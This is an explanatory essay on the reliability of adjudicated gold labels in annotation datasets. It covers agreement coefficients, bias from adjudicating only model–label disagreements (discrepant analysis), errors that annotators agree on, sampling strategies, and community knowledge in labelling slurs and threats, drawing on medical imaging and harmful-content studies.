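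D_e = (2 × 202 × 26) / (228 × 227) = 0.203

alpha = 1 − 0.193/0.203 = 0.05

Only 11% of all judgements were "no error", so random pairs of judgements would agree 80% of the time. The experts agreed 81% of the time, and almost all their agreement was on "error". When one expert found no error, the other agreed in only 4 of 26 cases (15%), hardly more than the 11% expected by chance.

Agreement could be this low even if the experts weren't guessing, because the researchers had chosen sections that probably contained errors, which left few clear "no error" cases to agree on. With only 114 sections, the estimate is also rough (95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.27). *Beyond Majority Vote* doesn't report how well adjudicators agree on a random sample.

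Some researchers prefer a measure that is less sensitive to this imbalance. *AdaGuard* (2026), which presents a model for checking whether content complies with a policy, uses Gwet's AC1 for this reason. AC1 has the same form as kappa but takes chance agreement to be 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of judgements that use one of the two labels. For the medical experts, π is 0.886 and chance agreement is 0.20 instead of 0.80, so AC1 is 0.76, compared with 0.47 for the fact checkers. AC1 therefore ranks the experts as more consistent than the fact checkers, while alpha ranks them as less consistent.

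If the doubly judged sections are typical, a different expert would have changed the label of about 160 of the 834 sections, and a different fact checker would have changed about 270. These numbers are easier for dataset users to interpret than either coefficient. They imply that the experts were wrong in at least 10% of their judgements on such sections, and the fact checkers in at least 16%.

An expert and a fact checker agreed on 73% of the sections, compared with 67% for two fact checkers and 81% for two experts. When an expert and a fact checker disagreed, the expert was about twice as likely to be the one who found an error. They can disagree even if each is consistent, because they work in different ways. For example, one chatbot wrote that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. The medical expert saw nothing wrong with this, but the fact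 checker found a hospital page that didn't list these effects and concluded that the chatbot had made them up.

### The same detector at 2% and 90% precision

The language model's measured precision as an error detector depended heavily on the reference labels. The researchers first scored it on only the 1,339 sections on which all first readers agreed. The model found five of the six errors in this set, but its precision was 2% because it also flagged a few hundred sections that the readers had passed. When the researchers added the adjudicators' decisions, its precision rose to 90%, whether the adjudicators were experts or fact checkers.

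The 90% is somewhat inflated because the model's own flags had helped decide which sections the adjudicators saw, and the adjudicators read its comments. The researchers therefore reran GPT-5, and also ran Gemini 3.5 Flash, without sending the new flags to adjudication. Precision was between 81% and 83%, which may be too low because real errors that nobody had adjudicated counted as false alarms. Either way, most of the increase from 2% came from having someone review sections that the first readers had passed.

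A much smaller change in the labels can also change a result. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026), a classifier of model outputs had a precision of 0.975 with a second annotator's labels alone, 0.950 when an adjudicator reviewed only the disputes in which the human label contradicted the classifier, and 0.900 when an adjudicator who could not see the earlier labels reviewed every dispute. That last adjudicator supplied only 15 of the 98 final labels. Reviewing only the labels that contradict a classifier tends to favour it.

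### Whole procedures repeated on medical images

Researchers in medical imaging have repeated entire procedures with new people. The closest match to dual annotation with expert resolution comes from a Wisconsin centre that grades eye photographs. *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (Domalpally, Trane and colleagues, 2018) compares three ways of grading diabetic damage in 129 eyes on a 12-step scale: a single reader, a majority of three or more readers, and two readers with a senior reader who settled their differences. The researchers then repeated each method from the start, which for adjudication meant two new readers and a different adjudicator.

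All three methods scored above 0.8 on weighted kappa, which gives partial credit when two grades are close. The majority vote scored highest, but it left 11% of the eyes (about 14) ungradable, compared with 1.5% for the other methods. Domalpally and colleagues therefore recommend adjudication. If the ungradable eyes were also the hardest and did not count towards kappa, the majority vote may have scored highest only because it was measured on easier eyes. It isn't clear from the abstract whether this happened. The single reader's result suggests that adjudication adds little reproducibility when every reader has more than ten years' experience.

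Chest X-rays produced much less agreement. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, had two separate panels of three radiologists look for six conditions in 1,100 images. The radiologists first worked alone, then discussed their disagreements anonymously online for two rounds or more. Like Krause and colleagues, they call this adjudication, although no outside expert took part. The table gives the alpha between the two panels after two rounds, and for simpler ways of reaching a label:

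| Condition | One reader each | Majority of three | Positive if any reader flags it | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lungs | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

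Majority voting made the labels more reproducible for every condition. Discussion clearly improved reproducibility further only for fractures and fluid in the lungs. It slightly reduced agreement between the two panels on nodules, because one panel more often settled on "possible" where the other chose "absent", and the analysis counted "possible" as present.

Agreement within a panel did not reliably predict agreement between panels. Discussion resolved 88% of disagreements within two rounds, yet one panel still found 25 to 66 more positive images than the other for every condition except fractures. In one case of a possible collapsed lung, each panel reached a consensus, but they came to opposite conclusions. The same could happen with two moderation teams that each discuss borderline posts until they agree.

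The reason for a disagreement affects whether discussion helps. Radiologists who had overlooked a fracture usually accepted it once a colleague pointed it out, so counting a case as positive if any one of them flagged it worked as well as discussion. Whether faint shadows amount to fluid in the lungs depends on where the radiologist sets the threshold, and Duggan and colleagues recommend defining such thresholds clearly. In harmful-content data, annotators can similarly overlook a threat hidden in a long post, whereas separating harsh criticism from abuse requires a threshold. A new adjudicator will probably reproduce decisions about overlooked content more reliably than decisions about thresholds.

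In a comparison of five panels, those with a written rubric needed fewer rounds to agree, but their grades were not clearly more reproducible. In *Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019), five panels, each of three retina specialists, settled grades for the same 499 photographs. One panel met in person, two worked remotely, and two worked remotely with a rubric that made them assess individual features. Weighted kappa with the in-person panel was 0.948 and 0.943 for the remote panels without the rubric, and 0.921 and 0.963 for those with it. The gap between the two rubric panels is larger than the gap between the averages for the two methods.

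These kappas are not comparable with the alphas for chest X-rays. Ali and colleagues weighted disagreements by the square of the distance between grades, so a two-step difference counts four times as much as a one-step difference. Panels can therefore score above 0.9 even if they often differ by one step. Under a content policy, a one-step difference may determine whether a post is removed.

Who is on a panel can also influence its decisions. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (2019), Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues designed an online system for settling disputes about sleep recordings. While designing it, they recorded three technologists discussing cases in person. The discussion sometimes favoured the most dominant person or the one who seemed most expert, so the researchers hid identities in the online system. They also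 noticed that changing the display settings could end a dispute without any argument. A second adjudicator who views the same recording or post in a different layout is doing a slightly different task from the first.

### Harmful-content datasets

None of the papers on harmful-content datasets discussed here reports how often a second adjudicator made the same decision on the same disputed items. For example, Vidgen and colleagues do not report having both of their experts judge any of the disputed tweets in the East Asian prejudice dataset.

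*RuleSafe-VL* (2026), a test of whether models can apply moderation rules to images and text, comes closest to checking whether a second adjudicator would decide the same way. Experts who had taken no part in the adjudication judged 450 items again. This is a useful check on the finished labels, but it measures whether the adjudicators' decisions are reproducible only if the results for disputed items are reported separately. The adjudicators could confirm a label, revise it, or remove an item for which they found no stable interpretation of the policy. Another adjudicator might not remove the same items, and nobody can check the removals unless the developers keep those items.

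Other projects have repeated part of the labelling. In *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content* (2024), two researchers relabelled 500 comments that professional policy raters had already judged, and a third helped resolve their differences. They thought that 8% of the comments labelled as harmless might break one of four policies. But the raters had seen the surrounding page and conversation, and the researchers had not. Some of the differences therefore come from what each group saw rather than how they judged it.

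For *ToxiFrench* (2025), a dataset of French comments, the main annotator relabelled 500 comments and gave the same label 97–98% of the time. A second annotator agreed with the main annotator on about 90%. One person can apply a standard very consistently while someone else applies a different one. *ToxiFrench* concludes that no classifier can do better than about 90% on the dataset. That doesn't follow, because a classifier trained on the main annotator's labels could learn that person's standard and agree with them more often than the second annotator did.

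Similar totals are weak evidence that two reviewers agree, as the sexism dataset EDOS showed. In *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026), two people reviewed the same 200 of the 1,874 conversations that a language model had flagged, discussed their disagreements, and divided the rest between them. One made 78 corrections to the model's labels and the other made 91. These totals suggest that neither was much stricter than the other, but they don't show that both would have corrected the same conversations.

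Experts who label harmful content independently often differ, so adjudicators are unlikely to agree on nearly every dispute. In *BiaSWE*, two to four experts labelled each of 450 Swedish posts, and they disagreed about whether 104 of them were misogynistic. The items sent to an adjudicator should be harder than these posts, because annotators have already disagreed about them.

### Choosing a sample and reporting the result

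A dataset builder can start with a random sample of disputed items. The second adjudicator should have the same qualifications as the first, see the same material, and not see the first decision. Yang and Wang (2026), in *From topology-optimization brief to solver-checked release*, did this in an engineering study. Wang judged contested outputs from language models, and Yang repeated the work without knowing Wang's verdicts or which model had produced each output. They agreed on 33 of 41, with a kappa of 0.60. Both wrote the paper and probably share assumptions, so an adjudicator from outside the project would be a stricter test.

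The sample should contain enough of each kind of decision. In *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a study of AI code review, a language model rechecked 40 decisions and agreed with all of them. In most of these, the first judge had accepted a reported defect as real, so the check revealed little about defects that had been wrongly rejected. Agreement on all 40 is also compatible with a disagreement rate of about 7%. As a rule of thumb, if n checks produce no disagreement, the true rate could still be as high as 3/n, so ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 checks with no disagreement.

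A smaller sample is enough when adjudicators often disagree. If two adjudicators differ on about 20% of disputes, a random sample of 100 disputes measures the rate to within about 8 percentage points, and 400 to within about 4. Estimates for small subgroups remain uncertain. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), which tests AI agents that operate phones, two experts labelled 40 borderline cases, and the 95% interval for their kappa ran from 0.57 to 0.91.

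If "violates" decisions are rare, the developers can sample them more heavily and correct for this afterwards. Suppose 35% of an adjudicator's decisions are "violates", and a colleague rechecks 100 decisions of each kind. She agrees with 90 of the "violates" decisions and 80 of the "allowed" ones. The agreement rate for all disputes is then 0.35 × 90% + 0.65 × 80% = 83.5%, compared with 85% in the raw sample. Kappa and alpha need the same correction.

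Rechecking disputed items cannot show how the final labels would differ with different annotators. To measure that, the developers need two new annotators and a new adjudicator to repeat every step on a second sample, drawn at random from the whole dataset, including items on which the first pair agreed. Most of these items are easy, so final labels will differ less often than among disputed items, and the developers need a larger sample to measure the difference well. If 5% of labels change, 400 items give a margin of error of about 2 percentage points.

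A full table of how the two adjudicators' decisions matched is the most useful thing to publish, because readers can calculate any coefficient from it. Agreement on the rarer label should also be reported separately, as the medical experts' 4 out of 26 shows. A good example is *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning by language models, which for its first annotators reports raw agreement, alpha with confidence intervals, and agreement on the rarer label. It calculates the intervals by resampling whole questions, because judgements about the same question are not independent. Judgements about posts from the same thread are not independent either.

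Developers should also work out how many labels the disagreement would change in each category. If a second expert would have changed 20% of the decisions in the East Asian prejudice dataset, only about 4% of all labels would change, since experts decided 22% of the tweets. But experts decided 40% of the Hostility labels, so about 8% of those would be lost, and some other tweets would be labelled hostile.

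Items on which adjudicators still differ need their own label or mark. The MDHJudgments researchers left such sections out when they scored the detector. But they could identify these sections only where two adjudicators of the same kind had judged them, and the rest of the dataset probably contains many more. *Hate Speech According to the Law* (2024) keeps the disagreement instead. Three experts in law and criminology judged whether tweets could lead to prosecution, and the number who said yes places each tweet on a four-step scale from "not prosecutable" to "prosecutable". They disagreed on one tweet because only one expert considered its timing and its implied reference to the US–Mexico border wall.

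A classifier's score should be reported with a second score based on a second adjudicator's decisions. Yang and Wang recalculated their results for each combination of their two sets of verdicts. If one classifier beats another under both sets, the ranking doesn't depend on which of the two adjudicators the developers chose.

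## Errors that adjudication never sees

An adjudicator can correct errors only in the items selected for adjudication. If only items that annotators disagreed on are selected, those that annotators gave the same wrong label stay wrong in the dataset, and a second adjudicator who rechecks the same selection will miss them too.

### Why annotators agree on a wrong label

Annotators may share a misreading of the policy. *TamilEOT* (Santhoshkumar, 2026) measures the effect of a similar mistake in labels produced by a rule. The dataset trains voice assistants to recognise when a Tamil speaker on the telephone has finished a sentence. Santhoshkumar first labelled the speaker "finished" if the other person took over, and "unfinished" if the pause fell inside one segment of the transcript. One person then listened to 197 clips without seeing the labels, and agreed with 95.9% of the "finished" labels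 in the main group but only 44.4% of the "unfinished" ones. The rule had recorded whether the speaker went on talking, and people often finish one sentence and start another. Two annotators who both made this mistake would agree on all of these clips.

Annotators also agree on wrong labels when they don't recognise coded language. Suppose members of a forum start calling refugees "the gardeners", and someone posts that the gardeners on Mill Street are due a visit. Two annotators who don't know the code think the post is about gardening and mark it "allowed". Reading more carefully would not help them, and a third annotator from the same pool would probably make the same mistake. An adjudicator might know the code, but she sees the post only if one of the annotators had doubts. If she learns of the code from a disputed post, the team should search the agreed posts for it too.

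Inattention is the third cause, and it probably gets worse when violations are rare, because annotators who have passed hundreds of harmless posts expect the next one to be harmless. Two annotators' lapses are often independent, so the second annotator catches many of the first's. But when something about the item misleads both, they agree on the wrong label. In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, annotators had to spot whether a language model's output contained an attempt to use a software tool. The paper attributes 11 of the first annotator's apparent misses to reading order. The attempt came after a block of program code, and the annotator read the code, took it for a direct answer and stopped. Attempts to use a tool were common in that sample, so rarity does not explain these misses. Two annotators could miss a threat at the end of a long post in the same way.

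The labelling software can also hide evidence. In the same study, it cut off one output before the relevant passage. The stored outputs also stopped at 4,000 characters, so neither a person nor the classifier could have found an attempt after that point. Ten of the 98 outputs reached this limit.

### Document labels that were wrong in one direction

RVL-CDIP, a widely used set of 400,000 scanned pages in 16 categories, shows how far a shared convention can spread. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and library staff probably assigned the original labels. For Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, seven student volunteers inspected every page over about two years. They found that 10.5% of the labels were wrong:

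| Kind of error | Share of all pages |
|---|---|
| The page fits none of the 16 categories | 5.2% |
| Another category is correct | 3.8% |
| The page fits two or more categories | 1.5% |

The errors were systematic. Of the pages labelled "letter", 31.3% were mislabelled, compared with 1.5% of those labelled "resume". The reviewers changed 84% of the relabelled letters to "memo" and 87% of the relabelled invoices to "budget".

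A common way to find label errors automatically is to train a model on the labels and look for items where it confidently predicts a different label. This works if most errors are isolated, but if many memos are labelled "letter", the model learns to confidently label memos as letters. RVL-CDIP also contains placeholder pages that say only that an image is unavailable online, most of them labelled "advertisement". Larson and Leach trained 45 classifiers on the original labels, and every one predicted "advertisement" for all 54 such pages in the test set, including the 11 that had another label.

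The best published model contradicts only 1.2% of the test labels. If the test labels are wrong as often as the rest, sending those labels to an adjudicator would uncover at most about a ninth of the errors, and less than a third of the errors for which another category was correct. The model also has an advantage on this test set, because 35% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate in the training set.

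The audit is weaker evidence about dual annotation because there is no record of two people labelling each page independently. The original dataset also came without category definitions, so Larson and Leach wrote their own after looking at each category's contents. They describe the line between letters and memos as frequently unclear. Some of the 10.5% may therefore reflect how they defined the categories. On a sample of 1,500 pages from five categories, the reviewers' Fleiss' kappa was 0.74.

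In the review, volunteers received batches of pages from one category and marked whether each page belonged there. The project lead rechecked every "no" and "unsure" but only a sample of the "yes" answers. Most pages that a volunteer wrongly accepted will therefore have kept the wrong category, which would make the 10.5% too low.

### Agreed and disputed speech labels

Santhoshkumar replaced the rule-based Tamil labels with labels from a language model that processed the audio, then estimated how accurate the new labels were. The calculation uses two sources of evidence, the other speaker's behaviour and the places where the transcriber divided the text, and separates clips on which they agreed from clips on which they conflicted.

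| | Share of test set | Label accuracy | Wrong labels, as a share of all clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources agree | 62.3% | 99.3% | 0.4% |
| Sources conflict | 37.7% | 93.5% | 2.5% |
| All clips | 100% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

On these figures, the agreed clips contain about 15% of the errors, which supports the usual practice of spending expert time on disputes first. But neither source is an annotator who read a codebook, and two annotators with the same training could easily make more of the same mistakes than a caller and a transcriber do.

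The estimate for agreed clips is also very uncertain. It comes from the 197 clips that one person heard once each. If the 99.3% comes from a simple count, it must mean one error in about 140 clips, and the true error rate could be anywhere from almost zero to 4%. At 4%, the agreed clips would contain as many errors as the disputed ones.

Two other choices probably make the labels look slightly better than they are. Santhoshkumar tested seven language models on these same clips and chose the cheapest of the three that agreed most closely with the listener. Three of the listener's answers were then changed after all seven models' labels had differed from them, which could only raise the models' scores.

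### Triggers that depend on the model under test

Some projects send an item to the adjudicator when a model's prediction differs from the item's label. This can be an easy way to find errors that the annotators agreed on, as it was in MDHJudgments, and it is a sensible way to clean training data. But it causes problems when the team uses the corrected labels to score the same model.

Suppose a model and a set of yes/no labels are each right on 90% of items, and both are wrong on the same 5%:

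| | Label right | Label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 85% | 5% |
| Model wrong | 5% | 5% |

When the label and the model are both wrong about a yes/no question, they give the same answer. Suppose both are right on 85% of items, both are wrong on 5%, only the model is wrong on 5%, and only the label is wrong on 5%. The adjudicator sees only the 10% on which they disagree. If she decides all of these correctly, she keeps the label where the model was wrong and changes it where the label was wrong. The model now matches the label on 85% + 5% + 5% = 95% of items, although it is right on only 90%.

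In general, let m be the share of items on which only the model is wrong and c the share on which both are wrong:

true accuracy = 1 − m − c

score after perfect adjudication = 1 − m

The score is too high by c, and no improvement in the adjudicator can reduce this. The size of the error depends on how many mistakes the model shares with the labels. The next table keeps both at 90% accuracy and varies only that overlap:

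| Both wrong on | Score against original labels | Score after adjudication | Labels right after adjudication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of items (independent errors) | 82% | 91% | 99% |
| 5% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
| 9% | 98% | 99% | 91% |

If the errors are independent, adjudication brings the score much closer to the truth. In the 5% case, it improves the labels but makes the score less accurate. The original score was correct only because the wrong labels that counted against the model happened to exactly offset those that counted in its favour, and adjudication removed only the ones that counted against it. A model trained on labels from the same annotators is likely to share many of their mistakes, as the RVL-CDIP classifiers did, so the lower rows are more realistic for many classifiers.

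The corrected labels also favour that model over its competitors. Suppose a second model, whose disagreements nobody reviewed, is also right on 90% of items and is wrong on half of the items with wrong labels, whether or not the first model was wrong on them. It gains credit on the 2.5% of items where it matches a remaining wrong label, but loses credit on another 2.5% where it is right and the remaining label is wrong. It therefore scores 90%, while the first model scores 95%. To compare the two fairly, the team has to review every item on which they differ. For yes/no labels, any remaining errors then affect both models equally, so their scores may be too high but the gap between them is right.

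A large study of eye screening in Thailand measured this bias. Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity*, compared a model with the graders who normally check retinal photographs. Retina specialists adjudicated the photographs on which the model and the grader disagreed, if at least one of them had found moderate or worse disease. For the others, the agreed grade became the reference. The specialists also graded a random 5% of the agreed photographs, and Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues used this sample to estimate what the scores would have been if the specialists had reviewed everything:

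| Moderate or worse disease | Disputes only | Corrected with the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model found | 96.8% | 86.2% |
| Cases the graders found | 73.4% | 61.1% |
| Healthy or mild eyes the model passed | 95.6% | 93.4% |
| Healthy or mild eyes the graders passed | 98.0% | 95.9% |

The specialists confirmed 96.2% of the agreed grades in the sample. The remaining 3.8% had a large effect because most photographs were in the agreed group and few showed disease, so even a small share of overlooked cases noticeably raised the total number of cases. Correcting for these errors barely changed the model's lead over the graders, which went from 23 to 25 percentage points, but it raised the estimated share of patients the model would miss from 3% to 14%. The paper's abstract gives only the uncorrected figures.

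The corrected figures are rough because the random sample contained only 75 photographs that both the model and the grader had marked as diseased. The specialists also tended to choose the more severe grade in ambiguous cases, as one might want in screening, so some of the "missed" cases may have been borderline.

### Discrepant analysis in medical testing

This procedure is the discrepancy analysis mentioned earlier, which medical researchers criticised in the 1990s under the name discrepant analysis. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (Lipman and Astles, 1998) describes it as a widely used way to estimate a laboratory test's performance. *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis* (Hadgu, 1996) objected to its use for new DNA-based chlamydia tests. The method makes a test's sensitivity (the share of infections it finds) and specificity (the share of uninfected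 people it clears) look too high, and Hadgu pointed out that this happens even if the test that settles the differences is perfect. The 95% score in the invented example is inflated in the same way.

Microbiologists still warn against discrepant testing. *The American Society for Microbiology collaboration with the CDC* (2024) gives it as an example of how evaluators introduce bias. When no trustworthy reference exists, the paper recommends the terms "positive agreement" and "negative agreement" over sensitivity and specificity. Similarly, if nobody has checked the labels that annotators agreed on, developers of harmful-content classifiers could say that a classifier "matches 95% of our labels" instead of "is 95% accurate", since some of those labels may be wrong.

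Studies still differ in how they use retests of discrepant results. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* (2026) retested discrepant results and reported that positive agreement "improved" to 95.3%. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* (2026) also ran a third test on its 86 discrepant results, which agreed with the new system 64% of the time. The paper reported these results but changed no scores, because the third test had been applied only to the discrepancies. This seems the better practice, since readers learn how the disputes turned out and the main figures stay free of the bias.

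### Repairing a one-sided rule

In *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, the researchers noticed the problem in their own work and changed the rule. Their classifier had flagged 40 of the 98 sampled outputs as containing an attempt to use a tool. Its precision, given earlier for the last three sets of labels below, started much lower with the first annotator's labels alone:

| Labels used | Confirmed, of 40 | Precision |
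|---|---|---|
| First annotator alone | 28 | 0.700 |
| After review of labels that contradicted the classifier | 38 | 0.950 |
| Second annotator alone | 39 | 0.975 |
| After review of every three-way disagreement | 36 | 0.900 |

The first review covered 13 outputs, all of which the annotator had labelled differently from the classifier. It showed the passage that the classifier had matched, without the surrounding text. Ten labels were changed, all to agree with the classifier. Any change had to go in that direction, because labels that already agreed with the classifier were never reviewed. Cohen's kappa between the annotator and the classifier rose from 0.713 to 0.936, but the researchers decided not to treat the higher figure as evidence of reliability.

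They then recruited a second annotator and set a new rule in advance. If the two annotators and the classifier did not all agree on an output, a third person would review it, seeing the full text but nobody's labels. This adjudicator reviewed 15 outputs and rejected the classifier's answer on six.

The repaired rule is much fairer because a decision can now count against the classifier. However, nobody rechecked the 83 outputs on which all three agreed, so the final precision of 0.900 could still be too high. It is also an imprecise estimate for other outputs. With 36 of 40 confirmed, the 95% interval runs from about 0.76 to 0.97, which includes the 0.950 from the one-sided review.

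*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared JEV, an inexpensive model that returns a verdict without an explanation, with GPT-6 on 990 items that already had labels. A team member who saw neither the labels nor the models' answers judged all 163 items on which at least one model contradicted the label, plus 20 undisputed items as controls.

JEV and GPT-6 both contradicted the label on 26 of 240 items that asked whether some evidence supported an answer, and the reviewer found that 24 of those labels were unsupported. Using the reviewer's decisions raised JEV's score from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%, which put GPT-6 ahead. Errors in the unreviewed labels could change these scores but not the order, because the reviewer judged every item on which the two models differed. If 5% of the 204 unreviewed labels were also wrong, each model's true accuracy would be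 about four percentage points lower.

Twenty controls are too few to establish the error rate among undisputed items, which could still be as high as 14% even if a reviewer confirms all 20. Controls are also meant to keep the reviewer from assuming that every item is disputed, but when they make up only 20 of 183 items, she can still guess that most are disputed.

### Sampling the agreed items

A team can estimate the errors that a trigger misses by drawing a random sample of the items the trigger did not select and having the adjudicator label them. The adjudicator should get these items mixed in with disputed ones, without the earlier labels, so that she doesn't just confirm those labels.

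In the example of the model and labels that are each 90% right, the model and the labels agree on 90% of items and are both wrong on 5%, so about 5.6% of the agreed labels are wrong. Suppose the team wants to know the model's accuracy to within 2 percentage points. It then needs the error rate among agreed items to within d = 2/0.9, or 2.2 points. The usual formula for a 95% margin of error gives the sample size:

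n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d² = 3.84 × 0.056 × 0.944 / 0.022² ≈ 410

If the adjudicator finds 23 wrong labels among the 410, the corrected accuracy is 95% − 0.9 × 5.6%, or 90%, give or take 2 points. The team doesn't know the error rate p beforehand, so it should plan with a pessimistic guess. At p = 10%, it needs about 700 items for the same margin of error. Halving that margin takes four times as many items.

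A simple random sample of this size is nearly useless for rare violations. In the earlier queue of 10,000 posts with 100 violations, where the two annotators' errors had a correlation of 0.3, both annotators would pass about 9,575 posts, including nine violations. A random sample of 400 of these would most likely contain none of the nine. Finding none would show only that the violation rate among the passed posts is probably below 0.75%, which still allows for up to 72 missed violations. The team could not tell whether its 91 confirmed violations were nearly all of the violations in the queue or little more than half.

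The team can improve on this by sampling suspicious posts more heavily. It might use a classifier to rank the passed posts, then check 200 of the top 575 and 200 of the other 9,000. Each violation found in the top group counts as about three, and each one in the lower group counts as 45. These weights keep the estimate unbiased because the team knows every post's chance of selection. The team can't skip the lower group because a classifier trained on the same labels will probably give low scores to posts whose coded language the annotators missed. The estimate for that group will be rough unless the sample is large.

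Another option is to add known violations to the annotators' queue and count how many both annotators miss. With 100 such posts and a true joint miss rate of 9%, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points. This method measures inattention well but reveals little about misses caused by coded language or a misread policy, because the team can add only violations that it already recognises.

A sample can also understate the error rate because an adjudicator who sees too few items may miss a pattern. An earlier study of RVL-CDIP by Larson's group checked 1,000 training pages from each category and put the error rate at 8.1%, not counting pages that fitted several categories. The full review found 9.0% on the same part of the dataset, a gap that chance is unlikely to explain. Larson and Leach suggest that people who review a whole category see more of its borderline cases. For example, the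 reviewers noticed only after many pages that press releases appeared under both "news article" and "presentation".

When the sampled errors share a pattern, correcting only those items leaves most of the errors of that kind in the dataset. If a third of the sampled items labelled "letter" are mislabelled, and most of those are memos, the team should write a rule for telling letters from memos and relabel every item labelled "letter", including those on which all the annotators agreed.

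## Whose judgement the gold label records

An adjudicator can count the errors among items the annotators agreed on only if she knows what the correct labels are. In prescriptive annotation, a label records whether a written policy applies to a post. The argument for trusting the adjudicator is that she knows the policy better than the annotators do, so her answer is more likely to be correct.

The argument works only if the policy has an answer for the post, and if the annotators disagreed because they didn't know the policy well enough. Suppose a platform bans slurs used as attacks, threats of violence, and statements that demean people because of their sex. Two annotators have split over each of these invented posts:

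| Post | What they disagree about | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| "Happy birthday to the biggest queer on our street" | Affection or insult | Who wrote it, and to whom |
| "Spoil the final for me and I know where you live" | Joke or threat | How the two people know each other, and how people around them talk |
| "Women are too kind for politics. Leave the dirty work to us." | Compliment or contempt | Whether the policy covers praise that gives women a lesser role |

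Knowing the policy helps most with the compliment, if the policy's writers had such compliments in mind. For the slur and the threat, even an adjudicator who knows the policy well is guessing unless she has facts about the people involved.

### Reclaimed slurs

People sometimes reclaim a slur by using it to express friendship or pride, so whether a post containing one does harm can depend on who wrote it. In *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024), annotators judged how harmful such texts would be if the author belonged to the targeted group and if the author did not. Agreement between annotators, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.80 for in-group authors and 0.60 for outsiders. The same text can need different labels depending on its author, and an adjudicator who sees only the text has to assume whether the author belongs to the group.

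An obvious remedy is to choose an adjudicator from the group that the slur targets. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tested whether members of such groups agree with each other. They recruited 21 people from LGBTQIA+, Black and women's communities, and had six to nine of them label 100 posts for each of three slurs. The annotators said whether the slur was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech. Krippendorff's alpha was low throughout:

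| Slur | Is it derogatory? | Report it if the author is in the group? | Report it if the author is an outsider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.27 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| b-word | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| n-word | 0.19 | 0.17 | −0.06 |

The alpha of −0.06 may mean little, because most people would probably report the n-word from an outsider, and alpha can fall to zero when almost everyone gives the same answer. The other figures are harder to explain this way. Some of the disagreement came from cultural knowledge that only part of the group had. One person read a tweet about wanting "a lemonade moment" as a reference to Beyoncé, and another thought it was nonsense.

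So a different member of the same community would often have chosen a different label. But Chance and colleagues gave their annotators no training and no policy, and recruited them through networks for AI researchers. The study is good evidence that belonging to a group doesn't give people a shared standard. It doesn't measure how much the same people would disagree if they had a detailed policy on reclaimed slurs, and the experiment by Röttger and colleagues suggests they would disagree much less.

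### Threats, and people who live near them

Someone can know a policy thoroughly and still have no experience of the harm it is meant to prevent. Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2022), in *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, compared people with each kind of knowledge. They studied 1,851 tweets with images from young people connected to Chicago gangs. Two social work students labelled the tweets after a training course that included a week of observing the users' accounts and 100 practice posts. So did two Chicago residents, whom a local violence prevention organisation had picked for their knowledge of the area. The table gives the share of tweets to which each person applied a label:

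| Annotator | Aggression | Loss | Substance use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 2.9% | 15.9% | 11.7% |
| Student 2 | 4.8% | 15.3% | 17.2% |
| Resident 1 | 13.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| Resident 2 | 20.3% | 11.8% | 12.3% |

The two groups largely agreed on loss (grief, death or the imprisonment of a friend) and on substance use, but not on aggression. In about 95% of the cases where they differed, the residents saw aggression and the students didn't.

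In interviews, the residents explained some of the cues they had noticed, such as the difference between "throwing up" a gang's hand sign, which signals membership, and "throwing down" a rival's, which is an insult. Hand gestures made no significant difference to whether the students saw aggression. Additional students would probably have missed these cues too, and an adjudicator with the same training would have had no reason to overrule the students.

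Knowledge explains only part of the gap, however. Patton and colleagues suggest that the residents may also have labelled more cautiously, because a missed threat could end in the death of someone they knew. The students may have held back to avoid stereotyping young Black people. The researchers had also deliberately let the residents define aggression for themselves, so the two groups were not applying quite the same rule. A codebook can explain hand signs, but how cautious to be is a choice. The residents also differed among themselves on this, disagreeing about 13.4% of the tweets, compared with 5.7% for the students.

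Making a resident the adjudicator helps only if the relevant tweets reach her. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018) describes a project on tweets from the same network, in which young people from the neighbourhood or one next to it settled the annotators' disputes. The annotators' kappa for aggression was 0.94, so there was little to settle. If the annotators had overlooked threats that a resident would recognise, most of those tweets would have counted as agreed and never reached the young people. Local consultants had explained the slang to the annotators beforehand, which may have prevented some of these mistakes.

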